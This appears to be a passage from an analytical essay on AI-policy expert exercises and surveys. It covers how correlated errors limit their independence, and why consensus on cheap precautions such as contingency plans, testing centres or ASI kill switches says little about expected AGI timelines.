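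If RAND's exercises count as one source, there are six: Livermore, Ottawa, CSET, the Capitol, RAND and the practitioner survey. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, they count as 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent reports. Adding six more of the same kind would raise this only to about 1.8, and it would never exceed 2 however many were added. If the correlation among the original six were 0.2, they would count as three. An organiser with money for one more exercise would therefore do better to recruit people with different backgrounds and reading than to repeat a familiar format.

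The 0.5 is an assumed correlation between the groups' errors, not their answers, and nobody has measured it. Two groups that share a funder may still give the same advice because both are right. The formula is designed for numerical estimates, so it is only a loose guide to recommendations.

The results are probably more independent on some subjects than on others. Livermore and the practitioner survey had different funders and methods, and most of the shared reading appeared after the Livermore workshop. Their agreement that limited skills and data hold back military AI is therefore more persuasive than a recommendation that governments should prepare, which several organisers had favoured from the start.

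### Why agreement on action reveals little about pace

People can agree on a cheap precaution even if they disagree almost completely about how likely they are to need it. A precaution is worth taking if its benefit, multiplied by the chance of needing it, exceeds its cost. The amounts below are invented.

| Action | Cost | Benefit if AGI arrives within five years | Worth doing if the chance is above |
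|---|---|---|---|
| Write contingency plans | $50 million | $10 billion | 0.5 percent |
| Build a testing centre | $1 billion | $50 billion | 2 percent |
| Launch a crash programme to reach AGI first | $200 billion | $400 billion | 50 percent |

An analyst who sees a 5 percent chance of AGI within five years and one who sees an 80 percent chance will both approve the plans and the testing centre, and will disagree only about the crash programme. If the testing centre would save more than $1 billion by finding faults in today's AI, even someone who thinks AGI is impossible should support it, so that support would not show how fast they expect AI to advance.

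The Ottawa organisers separate no-regrets actions from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one scenario. Strengthening computer systems against cyberattacks is a no-regrets action. The necessary bets include emergency "kill switches" for ASI and an agreement that could enforce a moratorium on developing it. People who disagree about the pace of AI will probably disagree about these bets too, because someone who expects AI to stall has little reason to support them. The organisers want governments to pursue both kinds of action soon, arguing that the costs are modest compared with what is at stake.

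Some of the organisers' no-regrets actions could still cause regret. One is limiting the use of AI in key military decisions, which they also list among the bets. A commander who expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from faster decisions might deeply regret that limit. An advance paper for the Capitol roundtable similarly warned that some measures could be essential if AGI is imminent but counterproductive if AI develops gradually.

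Organisers could learn more about pace by making people choose between expensive options. The practitioner survey already used a suitable format, asking respondents to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI and other technologies. AI with software and cybersecurity received 22 points on average, and the other five received nearly equal shares. A future survey could ask respondents to divide a fixed budget between preparing for AGI before 2030 and getting today's AI into military service. People who expect AGI soon would then find it much harder to give the same answer as people who don't.
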